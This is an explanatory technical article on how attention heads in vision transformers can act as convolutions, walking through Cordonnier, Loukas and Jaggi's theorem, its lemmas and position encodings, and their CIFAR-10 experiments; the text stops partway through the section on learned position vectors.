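# Convolution-like positional offset heads in vision transformers

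## Attention heads, convolutions and the positions of image patches

A convolution-like positional offset head is an attention head in an image model that takes its information from a patch at a fixed displacement, such as the one directly to the left or two rows down, regardless of the image's content. Such heads matter because they link two designs for computer vision. A convolutional network computes each output from a small neighbourhood of pixels by design. A vision transformer uses attention heads to let each patch draw on every other patch, and training determines which patches count. In *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020) examined whether heads that are free to look anywhere in an image end up working like a convolution. Earlier work had shown that image classifiers built from attention alone could reach competitive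 accuracy.

### What a convolution computes

An image, for this purpose, is a grid of positions with a list of numbers at each: three numbers (red, green and blue) in the raw picture, usually many more inside a network. Each slot in the list is a channel. Write X(p) for the list at position p, where p has a row and a column. A convolutional layer with a K × K kernel computes, at each position q,

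Conv(q) = b + Σδ X(q + δ) W(δ)

The sum runs over the K² shifts δ that the kernel covers. For K = 3, these are the nine displacements from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), row first, with (0, 0) for the position itself. A shift is always the position that supplies information minus the position that receives it. Each shift has its own matrix of learned weights, W(δ), which turns input channels into output channels, and b is a constant vector. A 3 × 3 layer from 64 channels to 64 has 9 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights, regardless of image size.

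The formula implies that the layer has three properties. It is local, because positions outside the kernel contribute nothing. It shares weights, because the matrix W(δ) does not depend on q and is therefore the same at every position. It is also translation equivariant, meaning that if the whole image moves by a displacement t, the output moves by t and is otherwise unchanged, except near the border. A detector for vertical edges learned in one corner therefore works in the other corners too.

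Restrictions of this kind are inductive biases, which *On the Necessity of Attention-FFN Split in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes as architectural constraints that guide a model toward a specific solution space. According to *ConViT* (d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), the constraints in convolutional networks help them learn efficiently from few examples but may limit their performance when data are plentiful.

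### What an attention head computes

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer for machine translation and built it on attention, with no convolutions. A head in such a model has three learned matrices. For the position q whose new representation it is computing, it multiplies X(q) by the first matrix, Wqry, to get a query. For every position k in the input, q included, it multiplies X(k) by Wkey to get a key and by Wval to get a value. The score of k for q is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length d:

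s(q, k) = (X(q) Wqry) · (X(k) Wkey) / √d

The division keeps long vectors from producing very large scores, which Vaswani and colleagues suspected would slow learning. A function named softmax then turns the scores into weights that are positive and sum to one:

a(q, k) = exp(s(q, k)) / Σk′ exp(s(q, k′))

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the same scores are multiplied by ten, the first position takes more than 0.9999 of the weight. A head can therefore come arbitrarily close to selecting a single position, provided its scores are far enough apart. The head's output at q is the weighted average of the values.

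A layer runs several heads side by side, joins their outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one more matrix, the output projection. Cordonnier and colleagues rewrote this in a form that makes the comparison with convolution easy. Each head's value matrix and its own block of the output projection merge into a single matrix Wₕ, and the layer becomes a sum over heads:

Attention(q) = b + Σh [ Σk aₕ(q, k) X(k) ] Wₕ

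Both formulas sum input vectors multiplied by learned matrices. In the convolution, each vector is the input at one fixed shift, whereas in the attention layer it is a weighted average over the whole image, with weights that the head computes for each image. If head h puts all its weight on q + δ, the bracketed term reduces to X(q + δ) and the head acts as one cell of the kernel. Cordonnier and colleagues proved that a layer with one such head per shift can reproduce the convolution exactly.

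### The vision transformer

Attention compares every position with every other, so treating each pixel of a 224 × 224 image as a position would give 50,176 positions and about 2.5 billion query-key pairs per head. *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) presented the vision transformer, or ViT, which reduces this number by cutting the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. This gives a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches and about 38,000 pairs. The model flattens each patch into 768 numbers (256 pixels in three colours), and a learned linear map turns them into the patch's vector. The model then adds a class token to the start of the sequence. This extra vector corresponds to no part of the image, and its final state is used to predict the label. In the "Base" size, the sequence passes through 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by a small network that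 processes each patch separately.

One step on this grid is 16 pixels wide, so a ViT head that attends one column to the right takes information from a whole neighbouring patch. A set of such heads amounts to a convolution over patches, which is much coarser than a convolution over pixels. The class token has no row or column, so it has no offset. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, exclude it when they measure how far heads attend, and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one.

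Much of the evidence comes from two image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The usual version of ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes. DeiT also comes up repeatedly. It is a ViT whose carefully tuned training procedure, which relies heavily on image augmentation, made it competitive when trained on ImageNet alone.

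The ViT has little of the convolutional network's inductive bias. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that its attention layers are global, and that only the small per-patch networks are local and translation equivariant. With so little of this bias, their models ended a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size after training on ImageNet without strong regularisation. Pre-training on 14 to 300 million images closed or reversed the gap, and they concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". This does not explain how the large models caught up. They may have learned convolution-like heads from the data or found something better.

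### Telling a neighbour from a distant patch

In the attention formulas, the score for two patches depends only on their contents, not on their positions. Suppose a query patch shows sky and the picture contains two identical patches of grass, one directly below the query and one in the far corner. Both have the same key, so they get the same score and weight, and no choice of matrices can make the head give the neighbour more weight. More generally, shuffling the patches only shuffles the outputs in the same way, so such a layer cannot perform a 3 × 3 convolution.

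A vision transformer can classify images fairly well without position information. Dosovitskiy and colleagues gave a ViT-Base none and tested its features on ImageNet with a linear classifier that saw only five images per class. The model scored 61.4%, against 64.2% for the same model with learned position vectors. The variants with position information all scored between 64.0% and 64.3%, however they encoded it. Dosovitskiy and colleagues suspect that a 14 × 14 grid is small enough for any scheme to work. The choice of scheme matters more for offset heads than these accuracies suggest, because it determines whether an attention score can depend directly on the shift between two patches.

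Absolute position encoding, the ViT's method, assigns a vector P(p) to each grid position and adds it to the patch vector before the first layer. Write ⟨x, y⟩ for the dot product of the query made from x and the key made from y, and leave out the division by √d. In the first layer the score of k for q then splits into

⟨X(q), X(k)⟩ + ⟨X(q), P(k)⟩ + ⟨P(q), X(k)⟩ + ⟨P(q), P(k)⟩

The first term is content attention, which compares what the two patches contain. The two middle terms mix content with position. The last term is positional attention, which is the same for every image. The distinction between content and position is less clear in deeper layers, because position is by then part of the patch vector. Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* that the network can then move, copy or discard it.

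The term ⟨P(q), P(k)⟩ may depend on q and k in any way. For an offset head it must depend only on k − q, and whether this is possible depends on the position vectors. Vaswani and colleagues chose sines and cosines of the position with this in mind. For one wavelength and one axis, P(p) = (sin ωp, cos ωp). A fixed rotation turns P(q) into P(q + Δ) for every q, and the query matrix can learn that rotation. The dot product of P(q + Δ) with P(k) is cos(ω(k − q − Δ)), which depends only on the shift k − q and is largest when k − q = Δ. Combining many wavelengths sharpens the peak.

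The ViT instead learns its position vectors, which start with no information about rows and columns and gain it during training. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that nearby patches end up with similar vectors, as do patches in the same row or column. Mannes and colleagues examined four trained ViTs with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal vectors into separately active features. About 20 features in each model accounted for most of the spatial structure. In the model they describe in most detail, nearly all of these features covered a band of one or two rows or columns. A trained ViT thus has something like coordinates from which a head could compute a shift.

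Relative position encoding supplies the shift itself. Shaw, Uszkoreit and Vaswani (2018), in *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations*, introduced it for translation, where it improved on absolute encoding by 1.3 points of BLEU, a measure of translation quality, from English to German and by 0.3 from English to French. In the version that Cordonnier and colleagues use for images, with δ = k − q, the score is

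⟨X(q), X(k)⟩ + (X(q) Wqry) · r(δ) + u · (X(k) Wkey) + v · r(δ)

Here r(δ) is a vector for the shift, already multiplied by its own key matrix, and u and v are the head's learned vectors. A 14 × 14 grid has 27 × 27 = 729 possible shifts. The term v · r(δ) is purely positional, because each shift has the same value for every image and every query. Current vision models often keep a term of this kind. Swin Transformer V2, for example, uses a small network to compute it from the relative coordinates (*Active Spatial Guidance*, 2026). Rotary encoding rotates queries and keys by angles set by row and column, so position also affects the scores through shifts.

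### Offset heads, local heads and content heads

An offset head is a head h whose weights satisfy

aₕ(q, k) ≈ gₕ(k − q)

for every image and every query position, where gₕ is a fixed set of weights, one per shift, with its peak at a single shift Δ. That shift is the head's centre of attention. The relation has to fail where q + Δ falls outside the picture, since softmax must then place the weight somewhere else.

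Softmax exponentiates scores, so a head that adds a content score and a position score gives each patch a weight proportional to exp(content) × exp(position). For the head to behave as an offset head, the position score must vary much more from patch to patch than the content score does. Suppose the position score of the patch at offset Δ is 10 higher than that of each of the other 195 patches. If all content scores are equal, the patch at Δ receives 99% of the weight. If every other patch has a content score 3 higher than the patch at Δ, that patch still receives 85%.

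A content head attends to patches based on what they show, rather than their offset from the query patch. For example, a query from one ear of a dog may match the other ear, wherever it is in the image. The offset between the ears changes when the dog turns its head, so comparing two images makes it easy to tell content heads from offset heads.

Local heads are harder to separate from offset heads. A local head puts most of its attention near the query, and locality is usually measured by mean attention distance, the average distance from query to key weighted by attention. A head that spreads its weight evenly over the 3 × 3 block around the query has a mean distance of about 1.07 patches, while an offset head fixed on the patch to the right has a mean distance of 1. These values are nearly equal, though the first head averages nine patches and the second copies one. Santiago Toledo and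 Martínez also use the entropy of the weights, which is high for the first head and near zero for the second. But a head that attends to one of the four adjacent patches depending on content also has a distance of 1 and an entropy near zero, and it is not an offset head. The only sure test is to change the image and move the query, then check whether the attention peak stays at the same offset from the query. Cordonnier and colleagues did both, averaging attention maps over 100 test images and repeating this at a second query pixel. An offset head also doesn't have to be local, since one fixed on the patch six columns away meets the definition just as well.

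### Where locality comes from

A trained head can be local because of the architecture, the starting weights or the training.

Imposed locality is a restriction that training cannot remove. Every convolution has it, and so does the Swin Transformer, which computes attention only within windows of neighbouring patches. A patch outside the window gets no weight, however useful it would be. Finding local attention in such a model therefore doesn't show whether local attention suits the data.

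Attention heads can be initialised to attend locally and then left free to change during training. In the ConViT of d'Ascoli and colleagues, each head's positional attention starts out centred on a different nearby patch, and the head can later widen its attention or turn to content. They call this a "soft" inductive bias, in contrast to the "hard" one of a convolutional network. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) describes a variant that translates convolution filters into masks on the attention scores; training altered the masks where the initial pattern suited the task badly. If heads in such a model remain local after training, that is some evidence that locality is useful, though it may also be left over from the initialisation.

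Any locality in an ordinary ViT must come from training, because its attention looks scattered and unstructured at the start, as the maps of untrained models in *Weierstrass Positional Encoding for Vision Transformers* (2026) illustrate. Santiago Toledo and Martínez trained the same small ViT on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, under a plain protocol and under one with stronger augmentation. With the stronger augmentation, the lowest mean attention distance fell from 0.316 to 0.008 of the grid's diagonal, and they traced the drop to CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another. On their 8 × 8 grid, 0.008 of the diagonal is 0.08 of a patch width. The nearest neighbour is a full width away, so on average more than nine-tenths of this attention must fall on the query patch itself. Training had made the attention extremely local, but at a shift of (0,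 0), where it gathers almost nothing from the neighbouring patches that a 3 × 3 convolution would combine.

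## 2019: the proof that attention heads can perform a convolution

By the middle of 2019, attention could replace nearly all the convolutions in an image classifier. In *Stand-Alone Self-Attention in Vision Models*, Ramachandran, Parmar and colleagues (2019) replaced each convolution larger than 1 × 1 in ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, with an eight-head attention layer. Each pixel could attend only to the 7 × 7 window around it, so the architecture imposed locality, but the heads computed their own weights within the window. The attention network reached 77.6% accuracy on ImageNet, against 76.9% for the original, with 29% fewer parameters and 12% fewer arithmetic operations.

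Some of Ramachandran and colleagues' other experiments suggested that much of the model's accuracy depended on position. Their attention score added the dot product of the query with the key to the dot product of the query with a learned vector for the shift. When they removed the query-key term, so that a pixel's content no longer affected its score, accuracy fell only from 77.4% to 76.9%. Accuracy was 80.2% with relative position encoding and 78.2% with absolute encoding. The start of the network was the hardest part to convert from convolution to attention. Ordinary attention on the raw pixels gave 76.2% accuracy. This rose to 77.6% when they let the value matrix vary with a pixel's place in its 4 × 4 block, which made the layer more like a convolution.

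Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi asked whether attention layers process images the way convolutional layers do, since two networks can be equally accurate and still compute different things. Pérez and colleagues had shown that a transformer with several layers and unlimited numerical precision can carry out any computation, including running a convolutional network, but this does not establish how an attention layer handles an image in practice. Cordonnier and colleagues proved a narrower result about a single layer, and they wrote down weights that achieve it.

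### Theorem 1 and its conditions

The theorem concerns a layer with N_h heads, D_h value channels per head, and D_out output channels. If the layer's relative position encoding has at least three dimensions, the layer can express any convolution with a √N_h × √N_h kernel and min(D_h, D_out) output channels.

"Express" here means that for every such convolution, some setting of the attention layer's weights gives the same output on every possible image. A 3 × 3 kernel takes nine heads and a 5 × 5 kernel takes 25. Any spare heads can have their output matrices set to zero so that they contribute nothing. The 12 heads of a ViT-Base layer are therefore enough for a 3 × 3 kernel, with three left over.

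The proof also relies on two smaller conditions. Queries and keys must be at least as long as the position encoding, which real models easily satisfy. The kernel width K must also be odd, because the proof uses shifts from −⌊K/2⌋ to ⌊K/2⌋ along each axis, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This gives the expected nine shifts for K = 3, but it also gives nine for K = 2, where the kernel has only four cells. Listing the K² shifts directly, for example (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) for K = 2, extends the proof to even kernels without changing the rest of the argument.

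### Lemma 1: one head for each shift

Lemma 1 takes perfectly sharp heads for granted. It assumes K² heads with D_h ≥ D_out and assigns each head h its own shift f(h), so that every shift in the kernel has exactly one head. For every query position q, head h puts a weight of 1 on the pixel at q + f(h) and 0 on all others. The head's weighted average over the image then reduces to one pixel, and the layer computes

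Attention(q) = b + Σh X(q + f(h)) Wₕ

This is the formula for a convolution, with Wₕ in place of W(f(h)). Setting Wₕ = W(f(h)) for each head makes the two layers identical.

The last step is to show that Wₕ can be any matrix. Wₕ is the product of the head's value matrix, which has D_h columns, and a block of the output projection, which has D_h rows. If D_h is at least D_out, this product can equal any W(f(h)), because the value matrix can hold W(f(h)), padded with columns of zeros, and the output block can pass the result through unchanged.

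If D_h is smaller than D_out, the head's contribution must pass through D_h numbers, so its matrix Wₕ has rank at most D_h and cannot equal most matrices with D_out columns. (Cordonnier and colleagues give the rank as D_out − D_h, which appears to be a mistake.) The layer can still reproduce a convolution on any D_h of its output channels while leaving the others unused, which is why min(D_h, D_out) appears in the theorem. The limit does not apply when the input has no more than D_h channels, as in a first layer that receives only red, green and blue, because the value matrix can pass the input through and the output block can hold the convolution's weights.

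The paper's signs are inconsistent. The relative encoding measures a shift as k − q, as here, but Lemma 1 matches heads to shifts by q − k, so that head h attends to q − f(h). This doesn't affect the result, because a centred kernel that contains a shift also contains the opposite shift. Reversing the sign only swaps the heads for opposite shifts. For example, the head that would have attended to the pixel on the right attends to the one on the left, and the two heads exchange matrices.

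A filter that detects vertical edges shows the construction at work. It subtracts the pixel to the left from the pixel to the right, so its output at q is X(q + (0, 1)) − X(q + (0, −1)). Two heads are enough. One has the shift (0, 1) and multiplies what it finds by +1, and the other has the shift (0, −1) and multiplies by −1. Take a grey-scale image in which every row reads

2, 2, 2, 7, 7, 4

At the third pixel, the right-hand head returns 7 and the left-hand head returns 2, so the output is 5. The outputs for the second through fifth pixels are 0, 5, 5 and −3. The filter responds strongly on both sides of the jump from 2 to 7 and gives a smaller negative response where the row drops to 4.

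One head could not do this alone. Its softmax weights are positive and sum to one, so it can only average pixels, and the matrices that follow must do any subtraction. Because a head can average, some convolutions need fewer heads than the theorem suggests. A 3 × 3 blur, which replaces each pixel with the mean of its neighbourhood, needs only one head that spreads its weight evenly over the nine pixels.

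### Lemma 2: a position encoding that selects one shift

Lemma 1 says nothing about how a head could come to attend to a single shift. Lemma 2 supplies the means. Of the four terms in the score under relative position encoding, only v · r(δ), the product of the head's own vector and the vector for the shift, does not involve the image. Setting Wqry and Wkey to zero removes the other three, so the head ignores content altogether. For the remaining term, Cordonnier and colleagues chose what they call the quadratic encoding:

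r(δ) = (‖δ‖², δ₁, δ₂)

v = −α (1, −2Δ₁, −2Δ₂)

Here δ₁ and δ₂ are the row and column parts of the shift, and ‖δ‖² = δ₁² + δ₂² is its squared length. All heads share r(δ), which has no learned parameters. Each head has its own v, which depends on just three numbers: Δ₁, Δ₂ and α. Multiplying out gives

v · r(δ) = −α (‖δ‖² − 2Δ₁δ₁ − 2Δ₂δ₂)

The bracket is the squared distance ‖δ − Δ‖² except that it lacks the term ‖Δ‖². Adding and subtracting that term gives

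v · r(δ) = −α‖δ − Δ‖² + α‖Δ‖²

The last term is the same for every key. In the softmax it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor and cancels, which leaves

a(q, k) = exp(−α‖δ − Δ‖²) / Σk′ exp(−α‖δ′ − Δ‖²), where δ′ = k′ − q

The weight is largest at the target, the pixel whose shift is Δ, and falls with distance from it. As α grows, every other term in the sum shrinks towards zero relative to the target's, so the target's weight approaches 1. For a head centred on the pixel to the right with α = 1, v is (−1, 0, 2). The target has r = (1, 0, 1) and scores 1, the query pixel has r = (0, 0, 0) and scores 0, and the pixel to the left has r = (1, 0, −1) and scores −3. Each score is 1 minus the squared distance from the target, which matches the formula.

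The squared length in r(δ) makes a peak possible. If the encoding contained only δ₁ and δ₂, the score would rise steadily in one direction across the image, so the highest score would always lie on the border.

In an early version of the paper, Cordonnier and colleagues conjectured that no encoding with fewer than three dimensions could satisfy Lemma 1. A later version omits the conjecture, which is false for images of finite size. A two-dimensional encoding can assign each possible shift δ its own point on a circle, with r(δ) as the point's coordinates. If v points in the same direction as r(Δ), the dot product v · r(δ) is largest at δ = Δ, and lengthening v sharpens the peak without limit. However, a sharp peak requires very large weights. A 14 × 14 grid has 729 shifts, and if they are evenly spaced around the circle, the target's score exceeds the next highest by only about 0.00004 times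 the length of v. With the quadratic encoding, the margin is α. The third dimension also makes the score fall with distance in the image, so a head with moderate α attends to a compact neighbourhood.

### Centre of attention and locality strength

Cordonnier and colleagues call Δ the head's centre of attention. Later work that builds on the construction, such as *Transformed CNNs* (2021), calls α the locality strength. A head with α = 0 attends equally to every pixel in the image, and a head with a very large α attends to a single pixel. In between, the attention weights form a circular Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1/√(2α) pixels, cut off at the borders of the image.

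The weight on the target is easy to calculate for a large grid when Δ consists of whole numbers. The squared distance is a sum of a row part and a column part, so the sum in the softmax is the square of a sum along one axis:

a(target) = 1 / (1 + 2e^(−α) + 2e^(−4α) + …)²

| α | Target pixel | Each of the 4 adjacent pixels | Each of the 4 diagonal pixels | All other pixels together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
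| 1 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.007 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

At α = 1, the target's four neighbours together get more attention than the target itself, so the head blurs the image as well as shifting it. For the edge filter, the exact output at the third pixel is 5, but two heads give 3.83 with α = 1, 4.46 with α = 2 and 4.97 with α = 5.

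No finite α makes the other weights exactly zero, so in exact arithmetic the quadratic heads reach the convolution only as a limit. Computers round, however, and Cordonnier and colleagues remark that α = 46 is enough for hard attention, with all the weight on one pixel, in the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks commonly use. This is only half right, because the target's weight rounds to 1 but its neighbours' weights don't round to zero. At α = 46, the weight on an adjacent pixel is e^(−46), or about 10^(−20). Since 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10^(−8) apart, the target's weight rounds to exactly 1, as it already does at α of about 19. But the smallest positive 32-bit number is about 1.4 × 10^(−45), so the neighbours' weights round to zero only when α is near 104. A value of 46 would be right if softmax used powers of ten instead of powers of e. The error has no practical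 consequence, because contributions of that size disappear in the rounding of any normal output.

A large α is not sufficient if training also adjusts the centre Δ, because Δ can settle on a fraction of a pixel. A head centred on (0, 0.5) gives equal weight to the query pixel and its right-hand neighbour however large α becomes, so it never meets the condition of Lemma 1.

Cordonnier and colleagues also extended the encoding to five numbers, (δ₁, δ₂, δ₁², δ₂², δ₁δ₂), although the theorem holds without this extension. The extra terms let the bump stretch into an ellipse at any angle, so a head can attend to, for example, a short diagonal stripe of pixels.

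### Lemma 3: heads that blur

Sharp heads are sufficient for a convolution but not necessary. In an appendix, Cordonnier and colleagues replaced the condition of Lemma 1 with a weaker one that they argued is both sufficient and necessary. The weaker condition is useful for judging trained networks, whose heads are rarely perfectly sharp.

For a query position q, a head's attention map lists its weight on each pixel in the image. Each shift δ in the kernel has a target map, with a 1 at the pixel q + δ and 0 everywhere else. Lemma 3 requires every target map to be in the span of the heads' attention maps, meaning that it is a weighted sum of them, with negative coefficients allowed.

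The reason becomes clear once the layer's output is grouped by pixel instead of by head:

Attention(q) = b + Σk X(k) [ Σh aₕ(q, k) Wₕ ]

The square bracket is the matrix that the layer as a whole applies to pixel k. A convolution applies W(k − q) to that pixel if it lies in the kernel and a zero matrix if it does not. For attention weights that do not depend on the image, the two layers agree on every image exactly when these matrices agree for every pair of pixels. Now suppose the target map for shift δ is a sum of the heads' maps with coefficients φ(δ, h). Choosing

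Wₕ = Σδ φ(δ, h) W(δ)

gives the right matrix for every pixel. If some target map is not such a sum, the convolution that uses only that one shift is beyond the layer's reach.

Suppose neither head in the edge filter example is sharp. Head A puts 3/4 of its weight on the left neighbour and 1/4 on the right, and head B does the reverse. At the third pixel of the row, where the neighbours are 2 and 7, A returns 3.25 and B returns 5.75. Their difference is 2.5, half the correct answer of 5, so output weights of −2 and +2 give the correct result. The same weights work at every other interior pixel.

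The more the heads overlap, the larger the output weights must be. If each head put only 55% of its weight on its own side, the output weights would have to be −10 and +10, which would multiply any small error in the attention maps by ten. Blurred heads can therefore replace sharp ones, but a layer that relies on cancelling their overlap is more sensitive to such errors.

As stated, the condition is slightly too weak. It requires suitable coefficients to exist at each query position separately, but the matrices Wₕ are the same at all positions, so the coefficients must be too. For example, one head could attend to the left neighbour in even columns and the right neighbour in odd columns, and a second head could do the opposite. The two maps cover both neighbours at every position, so the condition holds. But because the output weights are fixed, a layer that computes right minus left in even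 columns computes left minus right in odd columns. A relative position encoding prevents this away from the borders, because each head's map moves with the query.

Lemma 3 also explains why the quadratic heads need the limit of large α. The K² target maps are independent, so covering them all takes at least K² heads. With exactly K² heads, there are no extra heads to cancel weight outside the kernel, so no head can put any weight there. At any finite α, however, a Gaussian bump puts a little weight everywhere.

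### Borders, stride and dilation

At the edge of an image, a head's target pixel may not exist. The leftmost pixel, for example, has no left neighbour, but the softmax weights must still sum to one. With the quadratic encoding and a large α, nearly all the weight goes to the available pixel closest to the missing target, which here is the leftmost pixel itself. The layer therefore behaves as though the image were padded with copies of its border pixels.

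Convolutional networks more often treat the outside of the image as zeros. The two conventions give different results for the example row:

| | Output at the six pixels |
|---|---|
| Two sharp attention heads | 0, 0, 5, 5, −3, −3 |
| Convolution with zeros outside | 2, 0, 5, 5, −3, −7 |

Cordonnier and colleagues add ⌊K/2⌋ rows and columns of zeros on each side of the image before the attention layer and discard the outputs for the added pixels. The pixel each head needs to attend to then always exists, and it has the value zero if it lies outside the original image. Without this step, the equality in Theorem 1 holds only for pixels far enough from the border.

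A convolutional layer with stride 2 produces an output only at every second row and column, which shrinks the image. The theorem covers stride 1, but a fixed step after the attention layer can reproduce stride 2 by keeping only the outputs at those positions. This gives the right result but computes four times as many outputs as necessary.

Dilation spreads the cells of a kernel apart. A 3 × 3 kernel with dilation 2 takes pixels at shifts of −2, 0 and 2 along each axis, so it covers a 5 × 5 area with nine weights. Nine attention heads can do the same, because their centres can be placed at those shifts as easily as at adjacent ones. The centres don't have to form a grid, so the heads can also reproduce a filter with an irregular arrangement of pixels, which standard convolutional layers do not offer.

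The argument also applies to sequences such as text or sound. In a sequence, the shift is a single number, the encoding (δ², δ) needs only two dimensions, and a kernel of width K takes K heads instead of K².

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Cordonnier and colleagues ran no experiments on sequences, and they say of an attention layer in that setting "only that it has the capacity" to convolve. For images, they also trained networks and inspected the heads.

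There is reason to expect that training would have difficulty changing this construction, because it adjusts weights by following gradients, and these shrink as a head concentrates its attention on one position. The gradient of a softmax weight a with respect to its own score is a(1 − a). For a head with α = 1, whose target has a weight of 0.32, this is about 0.22. With α = 5 it is about 0.03, and once the target's weight rounds to 1 it is zero. A layer that performs a convolution exactly therefore gives training almost no signal for moving its heads to other shifts. This matters when the construction is used as a starting point for training, as d'Ascoli and colleagues later did.

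The limit on channels is a more serious restriction in ordinary models. Cai (2023), in *Evolution*, notes that most of them divide the output channels among the heads instead of giving every head the full number. ViT-Base has 768 channels and 12 heads, which leaves 64 per head, so the theorem guarantees a 3 × 3 convolution with only 64 output channels. A ViT-Base attention layer cannot express every 3 × 3 convolution from 768 channels to 768, whatever its attention maps, because such a convolution has about 5.3 million weights, while the layer's value matrices and output projection have about 1.2 million between them. Cordonnier and colleagues therefore recommend heads with D_h = D_out, which makes the layer much larger.

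The networks that prompted the question also fall outside the theorem. Ramachandran and colleagues used eight heads per layer, one fewer than a 3 × 3 kernel requires, and each head received only an eighth of the channels. Their attention score has no term that depends on position alone, like v · r(δ). It uses position only through the dot product of r(δ) with the query, so the preferred shift can change with the query pixel's content. Such a head can behave as an offset head only if some part of the query is nearly the same for every pixel. The theorem therefore cannot explain why those networks matched convolutional ones, although it made convolution-like heads a plausible hypothesis.

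The theorem also does not make attention an efficient way to convolve. On a 14 × 14 grid, each head computes 38,416 weights, one for every pair of positions. A sharp offset head uses at most 196 of them, and a convolution never computes the rest. Cordonnier and colleagues note that an implementation could exploit the narrow Gaussian bumps to skip most of this computation, but it would then lose the ability to attend to any position, which is the main reason for using attention.

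Although an attention layer can reproduce a convolution, a convolution cannot reproduce a head whose weights change with the image. Cai expresses both operations in a single formula, in which a layer applies a kernel at each position. A convolution uses the same learned kernel at every position, whereas attention computes a new kernel for each position from the image. *Scaling Local Self-Attention for Parameter Efficient Visual Backbones* (2021) likewise treats attention as a source of convolution filters that vary across the image. The construction in Theorem 1 makes the kernel independent of the image by setting the query and key matrices to zero. A trained layer has no such constraint, and its heads may combine a preferred shift with a response to content in any proportion.

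## 2019: what heads trained on small images attend to

Cordonnier and colleagues trained small attention networks on CIFAR-10 and plotted where each head attended, to see whether training leads heads to the arrangement in the proof. In the most restricted network, each head could learn only where to centre its attention and how widely to spread it, while two other networks were less restricted.

### The networks and their accuracy

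Each network had six attention layers. Each layer had nine heads, to match the 3 × 3 kernels that are most common in ResNet18, the 18-layer convolutional network trained for comparison. A linear classifier predicted the label from the last layer's vectors, averaged over all positions. Training lasted 300 epochs, or passes through the training images.

Attention among all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image would require over a million weights per head. Cordonnier and colleagues therefore applied a 2 × 2 invertible down-sampling, which turns each block of four pixels into one position. No information is lost, because each position has 12 channels instead of 3 and keeps the colour values of all four pixels. The resulting 16 × 16 grid has 256 positions and requires 65,536 weights per head. One step on this grid covers two pixels of the original image.

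Each position had 400 channels inside the network. The parameter counts imply that every head had its own full 400 × 400 matrix, so the channel limit in Theorem 1 did not restrict the layers. Every layer could therefore approximate any 3 × 3 convolution as closely as desired, if training moved its heads to the right shifts.

| Model | Test accuracy | Parameters (millions) | Arithmetic operations (billions) |
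|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 93.8% | 11.2 | 1.1 |
| Attention, quadratic encoding | 93.8% | 12.1 | 6.2 |
| Attention, quadratic encoding with stretched bumps | 93.4% | 12.1 | 6.2 |
| The same model after pruning | 93.4% | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Attention, learned position encoding | 91.8% | 12.3 | 6.2 |
| Attention, learned position encoding and content | 87.1% | 29.5 | 15 |

The attention networks were less accurate when their heads were less restricted. The most restricted network matched ResNet18's accuracy, but it used more than five times as many operations and took more epochs to converge. Cordonnier and colleagues could not tell whether the slower convergence came from the architecture or the way they trained it.

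Every attention network in the table except the last has attention weights that depend only on position, so the weights are the same for every image. Content-dependent attention was therefore not necessary to match a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

Away from the borders, a layer whose attention weights depend only on the shift between positions is a convolution regardless of training, with a kernel that can be as large as the image. The attention maps therefore can't show that such a layer learned to be convolutional. The open question for these networks was whether training would shrink the kernel to a few nearby positions, with a separate head for each.

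### Learning only a centre and a width

With the quadratic encoding, each head's attention is a round bump defined by three learned numbers, so 162 numbers determine the attention of all 54 heads in the network.

Cordonnier and colleagues followed the nine centres in layer 4 through training. They started at random places around the query and ended on specific positions that formed a grid. In the finished network, the heads in layers 1 and 2 attended close to the query, while many of those in layers 3 to 6 had centres farther away. A network with 16 heads per layer showed a similar division, with heads that attended to almost a single position more common in the first few layers and broader heads more common later.

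The encoding permits only bumps, so their appearance is not a finding. The closeness of the early heads to the query is also weak evidence, because most centres started near it. Cordonnier and colleagues drew each coordinate of a centre from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, which puts about half of all centres inside the 3 × 3 block around the query and about nine in ten within three steps of it. Heads that are still near the query after 300 epochs may therefore have stayed where they started.

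The centres in layer 4 spread out during training, whereas a random draw usually leaves some almost on top of each other and large gaps elsewhere. They may have spread out because heads at different shifts give the layer more information than heads at the same shift. The outward movement in later layers also cannot be left over from the starting positions. It suggests that those layers benefited from a wider field of view than a 3 × 3 kernel provides.

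In an early version of the paper, Cordonnier and colleagues described such networks as a generalisation of convolutional networks, in which training sets the kernel's shape as well as its weights. They compared this with deformable convolution, a variant that shifts a kernel's cells off the regular grid. The comparison is loose, because a deformable convolution computes these shifts from each image, while a quadratic head's centre is fixed after training.

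### Learning the position vectors

The second network replaced the quadratic formula with a learned relative position encoding. It had one vector for each row shift and one for each column shift, and joined the two to form r(δ). The vectors started at random, so they did not initially encode that a shift of one step is closer than a shift of ten. The attention scores still did not depend on the image's content.

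Heads in this network could form attention patterns other than bumps, but not every pattern. Because r(δ) consists of a row part and a column part, the score is a number for the row shift plus a number for the column shift, and the attention weight is proportional to a row factor times a column factor. Such a head can pick out a single position, a whole row or a whole column. It cannot attend to just the positions directly above and directly to the right of the query, because giving weight to both means also giving weight to the query itself or to the position diagonally up and to the right.

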